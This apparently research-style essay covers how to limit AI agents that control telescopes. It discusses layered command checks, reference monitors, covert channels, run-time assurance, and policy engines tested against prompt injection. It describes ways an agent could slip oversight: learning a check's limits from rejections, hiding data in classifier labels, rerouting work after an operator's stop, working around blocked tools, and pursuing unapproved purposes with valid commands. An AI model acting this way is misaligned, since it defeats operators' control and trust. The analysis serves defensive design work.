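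*JW-ASTClaw* describes a system with perception, decision and execution layers. In the perception layer, one agent looks for images spoiled by wind or cloud, a second watches the sky around the Sun, and a third finds magnetically active regions and monitors them for flares. Fixed algorithms analyse the images, and a language model turns the results into advice with a confidence score.

The decision layer is a language model, MiniMax M2.7, inside a commercial framework called AutoClaw. It collects the advice and settles conflicts. For instance, if cloud is approaching and an active region is likely to flare, it can switch the telescope to a rapid observing mode and pause it when the cloud arrives.

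The execution layer turns the decision into commands. It accepts requests in ordinary language from scientists and the decision layer, and a language model extracts the wavelength, observing mode, scan range and timing. A fixed table then converts these into an ordered sequence of low-level commands. If the model can't interpret a request, the system returns an error and does nothing. The fixed table has some of the benefits of the Blanco's list, since the model selects observations and the table supplies the commands. But the model can still get the numeric settings inside those commands wrong, such as the exposure time.

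The advice also changes with experience. When the decision layer follows a piece of advice, the perception agent raises the weight w of the related knowledge to w + 0.1(1 − w), and when the decision layer rejects it, the agent multiplies w by 0.85. A weight of 0.5 therefore becomes 0.55 or 0.425. Each night a language model also condenses the day's events into a few lessons. The agents running in December would therefore have been somewhat different from those running in April, which is a good reason to put the limits in parts that do not learn.

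### One faulty command, six layers

The developers count six safety layers between the language model and the hardware. The model might, for example, request an exposure a hundred times longer than the camera allows.

The first layer is the prompt, which restricts the model to its subject and to a fixed answer format. This makes off-topic or malformed answers less likely, but a command with an absurdly long exposure time can be on topic and correctly formatted. The second layer is AutoClaw's format check, which rejects any answer that does not have the expected structure. The long exposure time is still a number in the right place, so it passes unless the expected structure also includes a maximum, which the developers do not mention.

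The third layer is the Central Decision Subsystem, the old control program, which tests every command against physical constraints. It should be the first of the six layers to reject the long exposure. The execution layer also checks exposure limits before it sends anything, but the developers do not count that check among the six. When the subsystem rejects a command, it returns an error message and the model can try again. This lets the model correct a mistaken exposure time, but a model trying to expose for as long as possible could also learn roughly where the limit lies and stop just short of it.

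If the Central Decision Subsystem let the command through, the fourth layer, the individual subsystem's software, would check exposure time, wavelength and scan speed again. The fifth layer consists of circuits that limit voltage, current and timing. A timing circuit might cut the exposure short, depending on how the engineers set it. The sixth layer consists of mechanical stops, interlocks and thermal fuses. The stops would have no effect because a long exposure moves nothing, and a fuse would act only if something overheated.

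The third and fourth layers therefore provide nearly all the protection against this fault. Different layers would catch other faults. For example, a mechanical stop could halt a part that was commanded to move too far, even if all the software had failed. The six layers are useful because they cover different faults, but they do not give six independent chances of catching each one. The last two also exist to protect the equipment, and by the time they act the observation is probably lost.

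A smaller mistake could pass all six checks. When JW-ASTClaw detects a flare, it takes five exposures, ranging from a fifth of the normal length to the full length, because a full exposure can saturate the brightest regions. If the model ordered only full exposures during a flare, every setting would be within limits, but the images could still lose the detail the telescope exists to record. The checks can establish that a command is physically allowed, but not that it serves its intended purpose. The developers describe the design as safe whether or not the AI is correct. That is reasonable as a claim about damage to the telescope, provided the layers work, but too strong if it also covers the data.

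### When the model is missing

The developers also planned for outages of the language model. Normally a remote model makes the decisions. If the connection fails, the perception agents stop using a language model and send plain summaries of their data, and a smaller model at the station, Qwen3.6-27B, is meant to take over the decisions. A monitoring program triggers this switch after three failed calls in a row, each with a five-second limit, and completes it in under a minute. A single successful call switches the remote model back on. If the local model fails too, the Central Decision Subsystem goes back to running the telescope by its old rules, with manual operation as the final fallback.

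This chain of fallbacks starts only when the model fails to respond. A model that responds promptly but makes poor decisions keeps control, and nobody has described a part of the system that would take control away from it. The developers say that the system never performs worse than the old rules, which should hold during an outage. While the model is working, however, it could choose valid observations that are worse than those the old rules would have chosen. The design also uses the Central Decision Subsystem as both the third safety layer and a fallback, so a fault there would weaken both.

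In production, the developers plan to run the telescope and its model on a network with no physical connection to the outside. Whatever the model tried to do, this would close the kind of channel through which OpenAI's models entered Australian government websites. During validation, however, the developers reached a remote model through a secured proxy. They state that no raw telescope data or observation commands crossed the external boundary, though the remote model must at least have received prompts and returned decisions. The isolated production system will have to use the local model, so its decisions will come from a different model than the one used in validation. The developers have not yet compared the two because the station lacks the hardware.

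### What the tests covered

*JW-ASTClaw* reports a test of the route from request to telescope, using commands for all seven subsystems and four wavelengths. The system carried out every command correctly, though the paper does not say how many were tried. This shows only that correct commands get through, since a safety check that approved everything would have passed the same test. The paper reports no test in which anyone deliberately sent a wrong command to see which layer would stop it.

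The missing test would be easy to run. With the camera disconnected, engineers could send the Central Decision Subsystem a few hundred impossible exposure times and count how many it rejects. They could then switch that layer off and test the next one. The system already logs the model's full answer and the Central Decision Subsystem's decision on every command, so the developers could also publish how often it rejects commands in ordinary use. Its two and a half years of earlier service are weak evidence on this point, because a program following its own fixed rules seldom produces a command that should be rejected.

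Most of the published validation concerns perception, and the developers did most of it by replaying archived data. On ten dates between June 2025 and April 2026, the cloud analysis found every case of cloud covering the Sun and raised no false alarms. On ten other dates, the system counted 102 active regions, while the official reports of the US agency NOAA list 100. The two counts agreed exactly on only four of those dates, so errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the totals. On those four dates, the positions in twelve matched pairs of regions differed by an average of about 8% of the Sun's radius.

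These results are good for a first deployment, but the samples are small, all from one site, and include no heavy snow or dust storms. They are only indirectly relevant to the system's limits. If the analysis missed a cloud, the model could order a pointless observation, and a check on physical limits would not block it.

### One system, many telescopes

The imagined observatory system would be connected to many telescopes, and software has long divided work among telescopes. Paneque, Jobst and colleagues (2026), in *RevolIACT*, trace the idea to the eSTAR project, whose software agents booked observations on several robotic telescopes and responded to alerts on their own. An account of eSTAR dates from 2008. Las Cumbres Observatory instead uses a central scheduler for its global network, which includes three one-metre telescopes on the same mountain as the Blanco.

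The Observatory Control System's *Custom Scheduler Integration*, a guide to software for running telescopes, describes a scheduler that gathers observation requests, readings from each site and the availability of each telescope, works out which targets can be observed in the time requested, and produces a schedule. Under this arrangement, a program such as BTSbot can request an observation, but the scheduler, a separate program, decides whether and when it happens.

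Language models have begun to do parts of this work. *StarWhisper Telescope* describes agents that write an observation list for each site of a supernova survey, analyse the images and propose follow-up observations. According to Paneque and colleagues, the survey uses ten small telescopes, and a central agent coordinates the work.

RevolIACT is a proposed network of ten to fourteen small gamma-ray telescopes, spread around the world so that at least one is more likely to see an event when it happens. Fourteen stations could have observed 61% of the 4,401 gamma-ray bursts in a satellite's catalogue at the moment of detection, compared with 17% for the two sites of the planned Cherenkov Telescope Array Observatory. Each station could have its own AI agent to schedule observations, monitor the weather and hardware, and react to alerts. A central agent would rank incoming alerts, assign them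 to stations without waiting for a person, hand a source from one station to the next as the Earth turns, and redistribute work when clouds cover a station. Paneque and colleagues describe these duties but state no limits on the agents' commands.

Unlike in the Las Cumbres arrangement, the same agent would decide what is worth observing and which telescope observes it, and no separate program would weigh its requests against anyone else's. The proposal leaves the ranking method to future work, so it is too early to know whether people could add such a program.

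Checks at each station would still matter, and would work much as they do at Ganyu. A station can refuse an order from the central agent, just as it can refuse one from a visiting scientist, based on its own weather and hardware. But no station has the whole plan. A burst that the array can observe is within reach of about two stations on average, so if one has clouds, the other may still be able to observe it. If the central agent kept sending both to false alarms, each station's orders would look normal on their own.

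A limit on the combination of assignments, such as a rule that one station must always stay free, has to be enforced by a component that receives all the assignments. That component must be separate from the central agent if the limit is to hold when the agent errs. Listing the permitted combinations soon becomes impractical, because two telescopes that each had the Blanco's 30,400 choices would have about 924 million joint choices.

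RevolIACT would also be harder to stop than the system at the Blanco, where a person can end an observation by halting the queue or closing the dome. RevolIACT's central agent is supposed to move work to other stations when one drops out. If an operator in Chile stopped a station because it was observing the wrong target, the central agent could treat the stop as an ordinary outage and pass the target to the next station to the west. To prevent this, the operator's order would have to stop the telescope and cancel the observation across the whole array.

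## What can be enforced from outside the system?

The Blanco scheduler's list and the old control program at Ganyu both work from outside the model, so they hold no matter what the model computes. Computer scientists built such limits long before language models existed, because they had to run programs written by people they had no reason to trust. They also worked out, sometimes with proofs, what these limits can guarantee. Their central device is the *command check*, which security researchers call a reference monitor. It is a test outside the model that every command must pass before it takes effect.

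### Three rules for a telescope

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Three of them translate directly into a policy for an AI agent. Suppose the observatories widen the imagined system's scope and let an agent request follow-up observations. The policy could be as short as this:

1. The agent may read all images. Until 06:00 it may also request observations of objects on tonight's approved list, with exposures of at most 120 seconds.
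2. The check refuses every other command.
3. The telescope accepts commands only from the check, which tests each one on arrival, even if it allowed an identical one a minute earlier.

Rule 1 applies *least privilege*, the principle that a program gets only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. This limits the damage from a mistake and makes it quicker to trace the cause. If somebody misuses the mirror cover, investigators can skip any agent that had no command for it.

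Rule 2 is denial by default, which makes omissions in the policy easier to notice. If the policy leaves out a command that the agent needs, the check refuses it and somebody probably notices the same night. If the policy were instead a list of forbidden commands and left one out, the agent could use that command for months before anybody noticed. The rule also covers commands that don't exist yet, such as one that the telescope's manufacturer adds in a software update.

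Rule 3 requires a check on every access, which Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation. They were wary of programs that remember an earlier approval to save time. If an astronomer removes an object from the list, the next request for it has to fail. The rule also covers start-up, recovery and maintenance, when engineers are most tempted to connect to the telescope directly.

A policy does little to limit an agent that can change it. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that whether a person can reach a file also depends on whether they can change the list of who may reach it, or change who may edit that list. Similarly, an agent that can edit the list of what it may observe can observe anything without breaking a rule. They also advise keeping the mechanism small. Normal use doesn't reveal a permission that is too wide, because people rarely try forbidden things, so somebody has to read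 the code line by line, which is practical only if there isn't much of it.

### What a check can enforce

Even a perfect check can't enforce every rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied mechanisms that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only what computer scientists call *safety properties*. These are rules whose every violation happens at a definite moment, after which nothing can repair it. In symbols, Γ is such a rule if

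σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is a step i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

Here Γ is the set of runs that obey the rule, σ is one run of the program, and σ[..i] is its first i steps. The 120-second limit has this form. Once the telescope has started a 300-second exposure, nothing the program does later can undo the violation, so the check can identify the exact command to refuse.

A check can't enforce the rule "The agent must eventually observe every approved object". However long the agent has neglected an object, it might still observe it later, so the check can never establish that the rule has been broken. In Schneider's example of a shop, a check can block everything the seller tries to do after the customer pays except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop working. Similarly, a check can block an agent from sending a forbidden message but can't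 make it report an asteroid.

A deadline in minutes does not make a duty to report enforceable. "Report an asteroid within ten minutes" has a definite moment of violation, but the check would have to stop time to prevent it. Schneider suggests counting steps instead of seconds. The check can enforce "report it within the next 50 commands" by refusing the command that would break the rule. But an agent that sends no further commands never reports anything.

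External checks can't enforce a ban on information leaks either, but for a different reason. Suppose the agent has read the staff rota and then requests an observation of object B. Whether that request reveals anything about the rota depends on what the agent would have requested if the rota had been different, and a check that watches a single run can't observe that.

A monitor outside the system can still enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak as a side effect. Schneider gives the example "no sending after reading a file". The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "nothing read", moves to "file read" when the program opens a file, and from then on blocks all sending, including messages that have nothing to do with the file. The strictest rule, which permits nothing, prevents every leak but makes the program useless. Tracking which data influenced which command applies the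 same idea while blocking fewer harmless actions, and it matters most when the data may be hostile.

Checks in series enforce all their rules together, so engineers designing a telescope policy can write several small checks and put each where the relevant commands pass. But a rule about "sending" covers only the operations that its writers recognised as sending. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find. On a telescope, these might include the free-text comment in an image file or the name the agent gives to a target.

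### Leaks through permitted actions

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the problem of running somebody else's program on confidential data while making sure it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages isn't enough. If the owner receives a copy of the customer's bill, the program can encode information in the amount.

A confined program can also leak data through file locks. Many systems refuse to open a file that another program is using, so the confined program can hold a file open to signal "one" and close it to signal "zero" while an accomplice program outside keeps trying to open it. Two more files serve as clock signals so that neither program misses a bit. If the locks are removed, the confined program can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and the accomplice can measure how fast the computer runs. Lampson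 calls routes like this last one, which nobody meant to carry information, *covert channels*.

A classifier that may only write labels has a channel too. One of five labels carries log₂5, or about 2.3 bits. Seven million labels a night could therefore carry some 16 million bits, about two megabytes, though the catalogue would then be nonsense and somebody would notice. A subtler program could falsify one label in each thousand. The choice of which label to falsify carries about ten bits and the choice among four wrong answers carries two more, which makes about ten kilobytes a night. That is plenty for a password, and an extra error rate of 0.1% would disappear among a classifier's ordinary mistakes. (The person reading the message would need to know what most of the labels should have been.)

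Lampson's simplest solution is total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, but he dismisses it as impractical. A better one is for the customer, not the program, to decide what goes into each channel. For example, the observatories could publish all labels at 08:00 in order of catalogue number, so that neither timing nor order carried a message. The labels would still carry one, because they are what the program is there to produce. Lampson suggests accepting some leakage and limiting how much the remaining channels can carry. He doubts that anyone can rigorously find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

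How much harm a leak can do depends on what the system reads. Rubin's alerts are public, so leaking them would harm nobody, but the same system may also read passwords or a partner's unpublished data. Lampson notes that a program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its wrong results, whereas the victim of a leak usually finds no sign of it. The simplest protection is therefore to withhold secrets that the task doesn't need, which is least privilege applied to reading.

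### Taking over before the limit

A telescope is also a heavy machine, and refusing a command doesn't stop it once it is moving. Control engineers deal with this through *run-time assurance*. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a monitor between a complex controller and the machine, which intervenes when the machine is about to leave its safe region. Engineers design the monitor separately from the controller, so they can use a new kind of controller without first proving it safe. This matters because methods for verifying new controllers have historically arrived years or decades after the controllers.

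Suppose a telescope built for night work must never point within 30° of the Sun, not even in twilight or during daytime maintenance. It turns at up to 2° per second. The monitor needs one second to react, and the brakes slow the telescope by 0.5° per second every second. The distance it travels before stopping is

d = vt + v²/(2a) = 2 × 1 + 2²/(2 × 0.5) = 2° + 4° = 6°

where v is the speed, t the delay and a the braking rate. The override therefore has to act at 36°. If it waited until 30°, the telescope would come to rest 24° from the Sun.

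A *Simplex* design is an override that switches to a simple backup controller at a fixed line. It is easy to check, but here it rules out a ring of sky between 30° and 36° from the Sun that the telescope could safely observe if it moved slowly. A filter could instead correct commands gradually. With these numbers the stopping distance is v + v² degrees, so the filter could permit 1° per second at 32° from the Sun and half a degree per second at 30.75°, as long as the telescope can't speed up during the delay. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes such a filter, which passes on each desired command unaltered if it is safe and otherwise substitutes a safe one.

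The guarantee holds only if the numbers used to calculate it are right. If the brakes worked at half strength, stopping would take 10° and the telescope would end up at 26°, so engineers have to use the worst value they expect. Stopping may also not be enough, because the Sun crosses the sky at up to 15° an hour. A telescope that stopped exactly 30° ahead of the Sun would be inside the limit within seconds and a degree inside it after four minutes, so the backup controller must turn the telescope away or close the cover.

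The method suits limits that engineers can state in measured quantities, such as angles, temperatures and wind speeds, when there is a known safe action to fall back on. Nobody can similarly measure how close an agent is to wasting a night.

### The argument that containment is impossible

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no check can contain a sufficiently capable AI system. The argument is based on a theorem from the 1930s, when Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no program can decide, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually halt.

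No program Harm(R, D) can always determine correctly whether program R, run on input D, will harm people. If such a program existed, we could take any program T and input I and build a new program that first runs T on I, without affecting anything outside the computer, and then carries out a harmful act. The new program would cause harm exactly when T halts on I, so Harm could decide whether any program halts, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy blocks its actions when there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. Since that strategy relies on Harm, they conclude that containment is impossible too.

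The proof is correct, but it concerns predicting harm before the program runs, and a check can work without that prediction. Suppose the harmful act is pointing the telescope at the Sun. Nobody can decide in advance, for every T, whether the new program will ever reach that step. The override at 36° can let T run for any length of time and act if the telescope approaches the limit.

The definition of containment also requires the control strategy to block everything harmful and allow everything harmless. If the strategy may block some harmless actions, the theorem no longer rules it out. A check that compares each command with a finite list of allowed commands always finishes, whatever program produced the command. But it refuses some harmless commands, such as a request to observe a comet discovered an hour ago that nobody has yet added to the list.

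Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this kind of reply. They grant that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, as they do for train scheduling, but consider this useless for a superintelligence, which people would want to use on epidemics, poverty and climate change with the state of the whole world as its input. This is a fair objection about usefulness, but it doesn't show that a narrow list of actions would fail to constrain the system. It also has little force for a telescope scheduler, whose useful actions fit on a list.

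The theorem does matter when the command is itself a program. If an agent's only tool is "run this code", the check has to judge arbitrary code, and by Rice's theorem, which the paper also cites, no general method can decide any non-trivial question about what a program will do. (Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but checking every state that one could reach is infeasible.) This is a strong reason to give an agent a tool such as "observe this target for this long" instead of a command line. The people who write the list also have to judge correctly, without help from any theorem, which commands are harmless.

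### Policy engines for AI agents

A fixed list of allowed commands works for a telescope, but a general assistant may have to pay a bill and then summarise emails. A permission that suits one task can be dangerous in another, so several research teams have built command checks whose rules change with the task.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a check on an agent's tool calls in which each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs, such as allowing the agent to send chat messages only to "alice". Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and the check blocks any call that matches no rule. It returns the reason for each block so that the agent can try something else. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

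Progent lets a model write the rules that limit an agent, which looks circular, so it checks proposed changes with a test that contains no model. An SMT solver, a program that checks logical formulas, determines whether the new policy allows only tool calls that the current policy already allows. If so, the change can't add permissions and takes effect at once. Any other change needs approval from a person or a fixed setting.

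Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly against *prompt injection*, in which a model mistakes text hidden in data for an instruction. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These runs automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions to imitate a careless user, so the results reflect how well the language model wrote the rules more than how well the approval step worked. With the initial rules fixed throughout, 2.5% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded.

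*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that guarantees like Progent's depend on correct and complete policies, which people write badly by hand, and that hostile text could lead the update step to relax the limits. The approval rule protects against hostile text if the approver is paying attention. Nothing in Progent protects against a bad policy, because a deterministic check enforces a mistaken rule as reliably as a good one.

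In *Sapien*, Google researchers Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) introduced a stricter system and a harsher test. The system's policies can specify the order of tool calls and refer to earlier results. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", the agent must first list the transactions, and may then send money only to someone on that list and only in the amount shown there. If the policy were just a list of permitted tools, the agent could send any amount to anyone.

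The test assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely and checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This comes closest to measuring a limit that holds whatever the model computes. The test used the 97 short tasks of AgentDojo and the longer tasks of Toolathlon, a benchmark with over 600 tools.

| Limit on the agent | Attacks ruled out, short tasks | Attacks ruled out, long tasks | Short tasks completed |
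|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | baseline |
| List of permitted tools | 82.7–86.8% | 32.4% | 0–2 fewer of 97 |
| Sapien | 93.2–95.2% | 64.6% | 1–5 fewer of 97 |

*Results from Tiffany and colleagues. Ranges cover four models; the long-task figures are for Gemini 3.8 Flash.*

On a sample of the long tasks, agents under Sapien succeeded in 43 of 80 runs and unrestricted agents in 45. Most of the lost tasks failed because the model that wrote the policy couldn't look at the data first. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's request, but the database called it "London Luxury". On long tasks, 84% of refusals led to an acceptable call within one retry. Short tasks usually couldn't be completed another way, and 11 of the 20 with a refusal failed.

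Sapien also slows tasks down. Long tasks took an average of 679 seconds with it and 548 without it. Short tasks took an average of 66 to 144 seconds with it, depending on the model, and 12 to 62 without it. Almost all of the delay came from writing the policy, since checking the fixed rules took less than a thousandth of a second per call. An observatory whose agent has one permanent job could have people write the policy once, test it during the day, and avoid almost all of the delay. That would suit a system like BTSbot, which is valuable because it can get a spectrum within minutes.

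A strict policy can make open-ended work such as programming much more expensive. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under rules derived from standards of the US agency NIST. On two tasks, each run 100 times per condition with OpenAI's Codex, the median cost per run roughly tripled, even when the agent succeeded. In 97% of cases, the increase came from the agent working around a blocked route by rebuilding its tools from source code or finding substitute data. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones. The policy made seven other tasks impossible by design.

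Those workarounds would worry an astronomer for reasons beyond their cost. An agent that can't get a measurement and uses a substitute without reporting it has broken no access rule, but it may have made the result unreliable.

### Valid commands, unapproved purposes

In about 82% of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out on short tasks, and 84% on long ones, the tool, the recipient and the order of calls were all permitted, and the harm was in what the agent wrote in a file or message. On the short tasks, 36% of all successful attacks came from one attacker goal that only required the agent to output a certain sentence, so the 82% partly reflects how the benchmark was put together. Progent has the same gap. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as tricking an agent into preferring one valid hotel over another.

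An agent can misuse its access even without an attacker. Suppose the follow-up agent starts requesting spectra of the objects its classifier labels with the least confidence, in order to improve the classifier. It breaks no rule, because every object is on the approved list, every exposure is under 120 seconds, and it is before six in the morning. But the observatories meant the time for supernovae, and nobody approved a training programme. The check can't catch this because it only compares commands with rules, and the commands don't include their purpose.

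Sapien tries to narrow the gap by asking a second language model a specific question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The second model can only refuse calls that the fixed rules would have allowed, so it never widens the agent's permissions. But it can make mistakes and an attacker can fool it, so Tiffany and colleagues assume in their worst-case test that it answers "yes" to every question. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that the check should always be deterministic. If the same run of actions could pass one time and fail another, nobody could verify the records afterwards or state what the policy guarantees.

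A budget for total telescope time doesn't reveal what an agent is using the telescope for, but it limits how much time can go to an unapproved purpose. The three-rule telescope policy has no such budget, which is a serious gap because 300 requests of 120 seconds each would fill a ten-hour night. A fourth rule can close the gap by refusing any request that would bring the night's total above two hours. This is a safety property in Schneider's sense, because any violation occurs at a specific request, the one that takes the total past two hours. The check must judge each new request against the whole run so far, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* recommends for policies generally, but for a budget it only has to store a running total. If several agents share the telescope, the total must cover all of them, or five agents could each use two hours without breaking the rule. An agent could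 still use its entire two hours to collect training data.

Permissions can also be set to expire. A check can refuse every command that arrives after 06:00, though it can't make an agent finish by then. Expiry helps most with permissions that people grant for a special occasion and then forget, such as access to a second telescope during one gravitational-wave event. Somebody has to decide what happens to work in progress when a permission expires. Saltzer and Schroeder describe this problem for files, where letting a user finish may be unacceptable if the data are sensitive, but cutting access at once may badly disrupt the work. An exposure of at most 120 seconds can be allowed to finish.

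Human approval is the only one of these measures that could catch a wrong purpose directly. The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper already defined a *prescript* as a rule that allows for human judgment before access is granted. There is some evidence that approval works. OpenHands, the coding product that stops to ask for approval, overstepped far less often than competing products. No attack on AgentDojo succeeded when a person reviewed Progent's first policy and every expansion of it. However, Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never, for example, allow payments without restricting the recipient.

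Reviewers who have approved several hundred harmless requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. How soon it sets in depends mainly on the number of requests. BTSbot has sent about two a day, which one astronomer could easily read. If a system that handles seven million alerts a night asked about one in a thousand, a reviewer would get 7,000 questions a night, or about one every five seconds for ten hours. Progent reduces the number by asking only about policy changes that let the agent do more, which made up 6% of policy changes in its tests. Sapien sends its refusals back to the agent, so that the user doesn't have to do the enforcing.

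The content of each request matters as much as the number of requests. If a prompt shows only an object's name and exposure time, the astronomer has only the information the check already had, and an unapproved purpose is just as hard to spot. The agent could add its reason, but that helps only if the reason is true. It may be easier to judge a whole night at once, as the Dark Energy Survey team did with its simulated schedules. Within a few minutes, an astronomer reading a list of sixty proposed targets would notice a run of odd objects with no supernovae among them.

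## Can a system read and answer without acting on the world?

Command checks, budgets and approvals restrict the ways an AI system can act, but an operator can also remove those ways of acting. If the observatories' system only receives images and returns answers, it sends the telescopes no commands to check. Engineers can come close to letting it receive images without affecting the world, though it then works with older data and can't follow up its own discoveries. Keeping its answers from affecting the world is harder, because people act on them.

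### Pushing data out

The most developed advice on how AI systems should receive data comes from industry. Power stations and waterworks run on *operational technology*, computers that measure and control physical machinery, and their owners want AI systems to analyse the sensor readings. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber agency and seven partners published joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It advises owners to push data out of the plant's network to the AI system instead of giving the system standing access to that network.

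With standing access, the AI system has an account inside the plant, connects when it needs data and asks for them. Anyone who takes control of the system gets the connection too. In a push arrangement, a program inside the plant starts every transfer, and the system has no way in. At an observatory, it could work like this:

1. After each exposure, a program on the observatory's own network copies the image and the few facts the classifier needs, such as the time, the filter and the position in the sky.
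2. It sends the copy over a one-way link. In the hardware version, known as a data diode, an optical fibre has a light source at the observatory's end and only a light detector at the other. Nothing can travel back, whatever the software at either end does.
3. A computer on the far side puts the copy in a *staging buffer*, a holding area where software checks that each file is an image of the expected format and records what arrived.
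4. The AI system reads from the buffer and never connects to the observatory.

A firewall, which is software that blocks unwanted connections, can enforce the same one-way flow more cheaply. But a configuration mistake or an intruder can reverse a firewall rule, while reversing a diode requires installing new hardware. For data that must cross into business networks, the agencies recommend "one-way transfer patterns", which covers both firewalls and diodes.

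On a link with no return path, the receiver can't ask for lost data again, as ordinary network software does. Suppose a one-gigabyte image travels as a million packets, and the link loses one packet in ten million. About one image in ten would arrive with a gap. If the sender transmits everything twice and the losses are independent, only about one image in 100 million would have a gap. This uses twice the capacity, and the sender still can't tell whether the receiving computer is switched on.

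The buffer also holds a complete record of what the system received, which is why the agencies want it audited. OpenAI needed months to find out what its model had accessed on Australian government websites, whereas an observatory with a buffer could list every file in minutes. The staff decide what enters the buffer. The agencies suggest exporting only the features or summaries that the task needs, so the images could go out while the staff rota and the network logs stay behind.

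That advice conflicts with the wish to give the system as much data as possible. CISA and its partners warn that if a plant's data is collected in one place, attackers could use it to plan more precise damage. They also note that readings that would normally soon disappear can persist in a model trained on them. These risks matter for a partner observatory's unpublished data, but not much for public images of the sky.

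A one-way link protects only the telescope from the AI system. If the computer that reads the buffer also has an internet connection, the system can do whatever that connection allows.

### Reading as an action

Nobody can pass the whole web, or every astronomical database, through a buffer, so systems usually query these sources live. The Australian cases showed that such a query can do more than read data.

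HTTP, the web's basic standard, labels the requests that browsers use to fetch pages "safe", meaning that the sender neither asks for nor expects any change on the server. A website's programmers can ignore this convention. For example, opening the link in a confirmation email sends an ordinary read request, but it often activates an account. Even a website that follows the convention spends computing time on each query, which its owner will notice if thousands of agents send queries at once.

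The system also chooses the wording of its query, which can reveal information whatever results it returns. For example, a search for the coordinates of an unannounced object shows the search provider that somebody is interested in that spot. Many websites also let any visitor write as well as read. OpenAI agents with web access for research posted messages on public wikis, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

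Collecting new data with a telescope is a physical act. At the Blanco telescope, one look at an object across the sky takes as long as about three ordinary exposures, and somebody else loses that time. Some large telescopes also shine a laser into the upper atmosphere to measure how the air blurs the image, and their operators have to keep the beam off aircraft. "Read access to the telescope" could therefore mean receiving the images it takes anyway or deciding where it points, which are very different permissions.

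### What a stored copy leaves out

Reading a *snapshot*, a copy that somebody stored earlier, is close to passive. OpenAI switched to cached pages in its own research after the Australian incidents, and its products offer the same choice. Its developer documentation page *Web search* lists three settings: live, cached and disabled. Live search is the default once a developer adds the tool. The cached setting searches saved pages without touching the live internet. If the developer leaves the tool out, the framework keeps search off even if the prompt asks for it. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a stored version for organisations with strict rules on data handling.

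OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, added a middle setting in June 2026. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Indexed Web Search* that it allows live search queries but lets the agent directly open only pages whose addresses the server has approved. Search results stay current, and the agent can't send a request it has worded itself to an arbitrary website. How well this works depends on which addresses the server approves, since opening an approved page could still trigger an action.

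How much a snapshot's age matters depends on how fast the subject changes. A year-old catalogue of galaxies is nearly as good as a new one, but a day-old map of a bushfire can be dangerously wrong. One-way transfer adds a smaller delay. If the observatory exports a batch of images every ten minutes and the buffer's checks take two, the images are between two and twelve minutes old when they arrive, or seven on average. A seven-minute delay would have roughly doubled the time BTSbot took to get its spectrum of SN 2024jlf. That is tolerable for a supernova, but it may be too long for a solar flare, whose steepest part can be over in a few minutes.

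A system that can't choose its next observation has a bigger handicap than delay. Suppose a new point of light appears near the centre of a galaxy, and it could be a supernova or a flare-up of the black hole there. The system's odds after seeing the images are

odds(supernova | images) = odds(supernova) × P(images | supernova) / P(images | black hole)

If both explanations make the first night's images equally likely, the fraction equals one and the odds do not change. A thousand more images of the same kind would not change them either. A spectrum would probably distinguish the two explanations at once, but the system can only wait to see whether somebody takes one. After some weeks the images would also distinguish them, because a supernova fades steadily and a black hole tends to flicker. But by then the earliest and most informative light from the explosion would be gone.

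An obvious fix is to add a second one-way link that carries requests from the system to the telescope. Together, the two links form a two-way connection, so the hardware no longer stops commands from reaching the telescope. Protection then depends on limiting which requests the second link accepts. If a request can name only one of 10,000 objects on tonight's list and one of three exposure times, there are 30,000 possible requests, about as many as the Blanco scheduler had choices. Each request carries about 15 bits, which is too little for a program or an email. The observatories could again follow up quickly, but the problem of permitted requests that waste time would also return.

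A station watching for flares can react quickly without giving the AI system control of the telescope. Ordinary software at the station could switch the telescope to rapid exposures whenever brightness passes a threshold, while the AI system receives the images and does the slower analysis. This works for events that engineers can describe beforehand. For a type of event that nobody has described, either the AI system needs a link for sending commands back to the station, or a person has to respond.

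### The answer that exposed Meta's data

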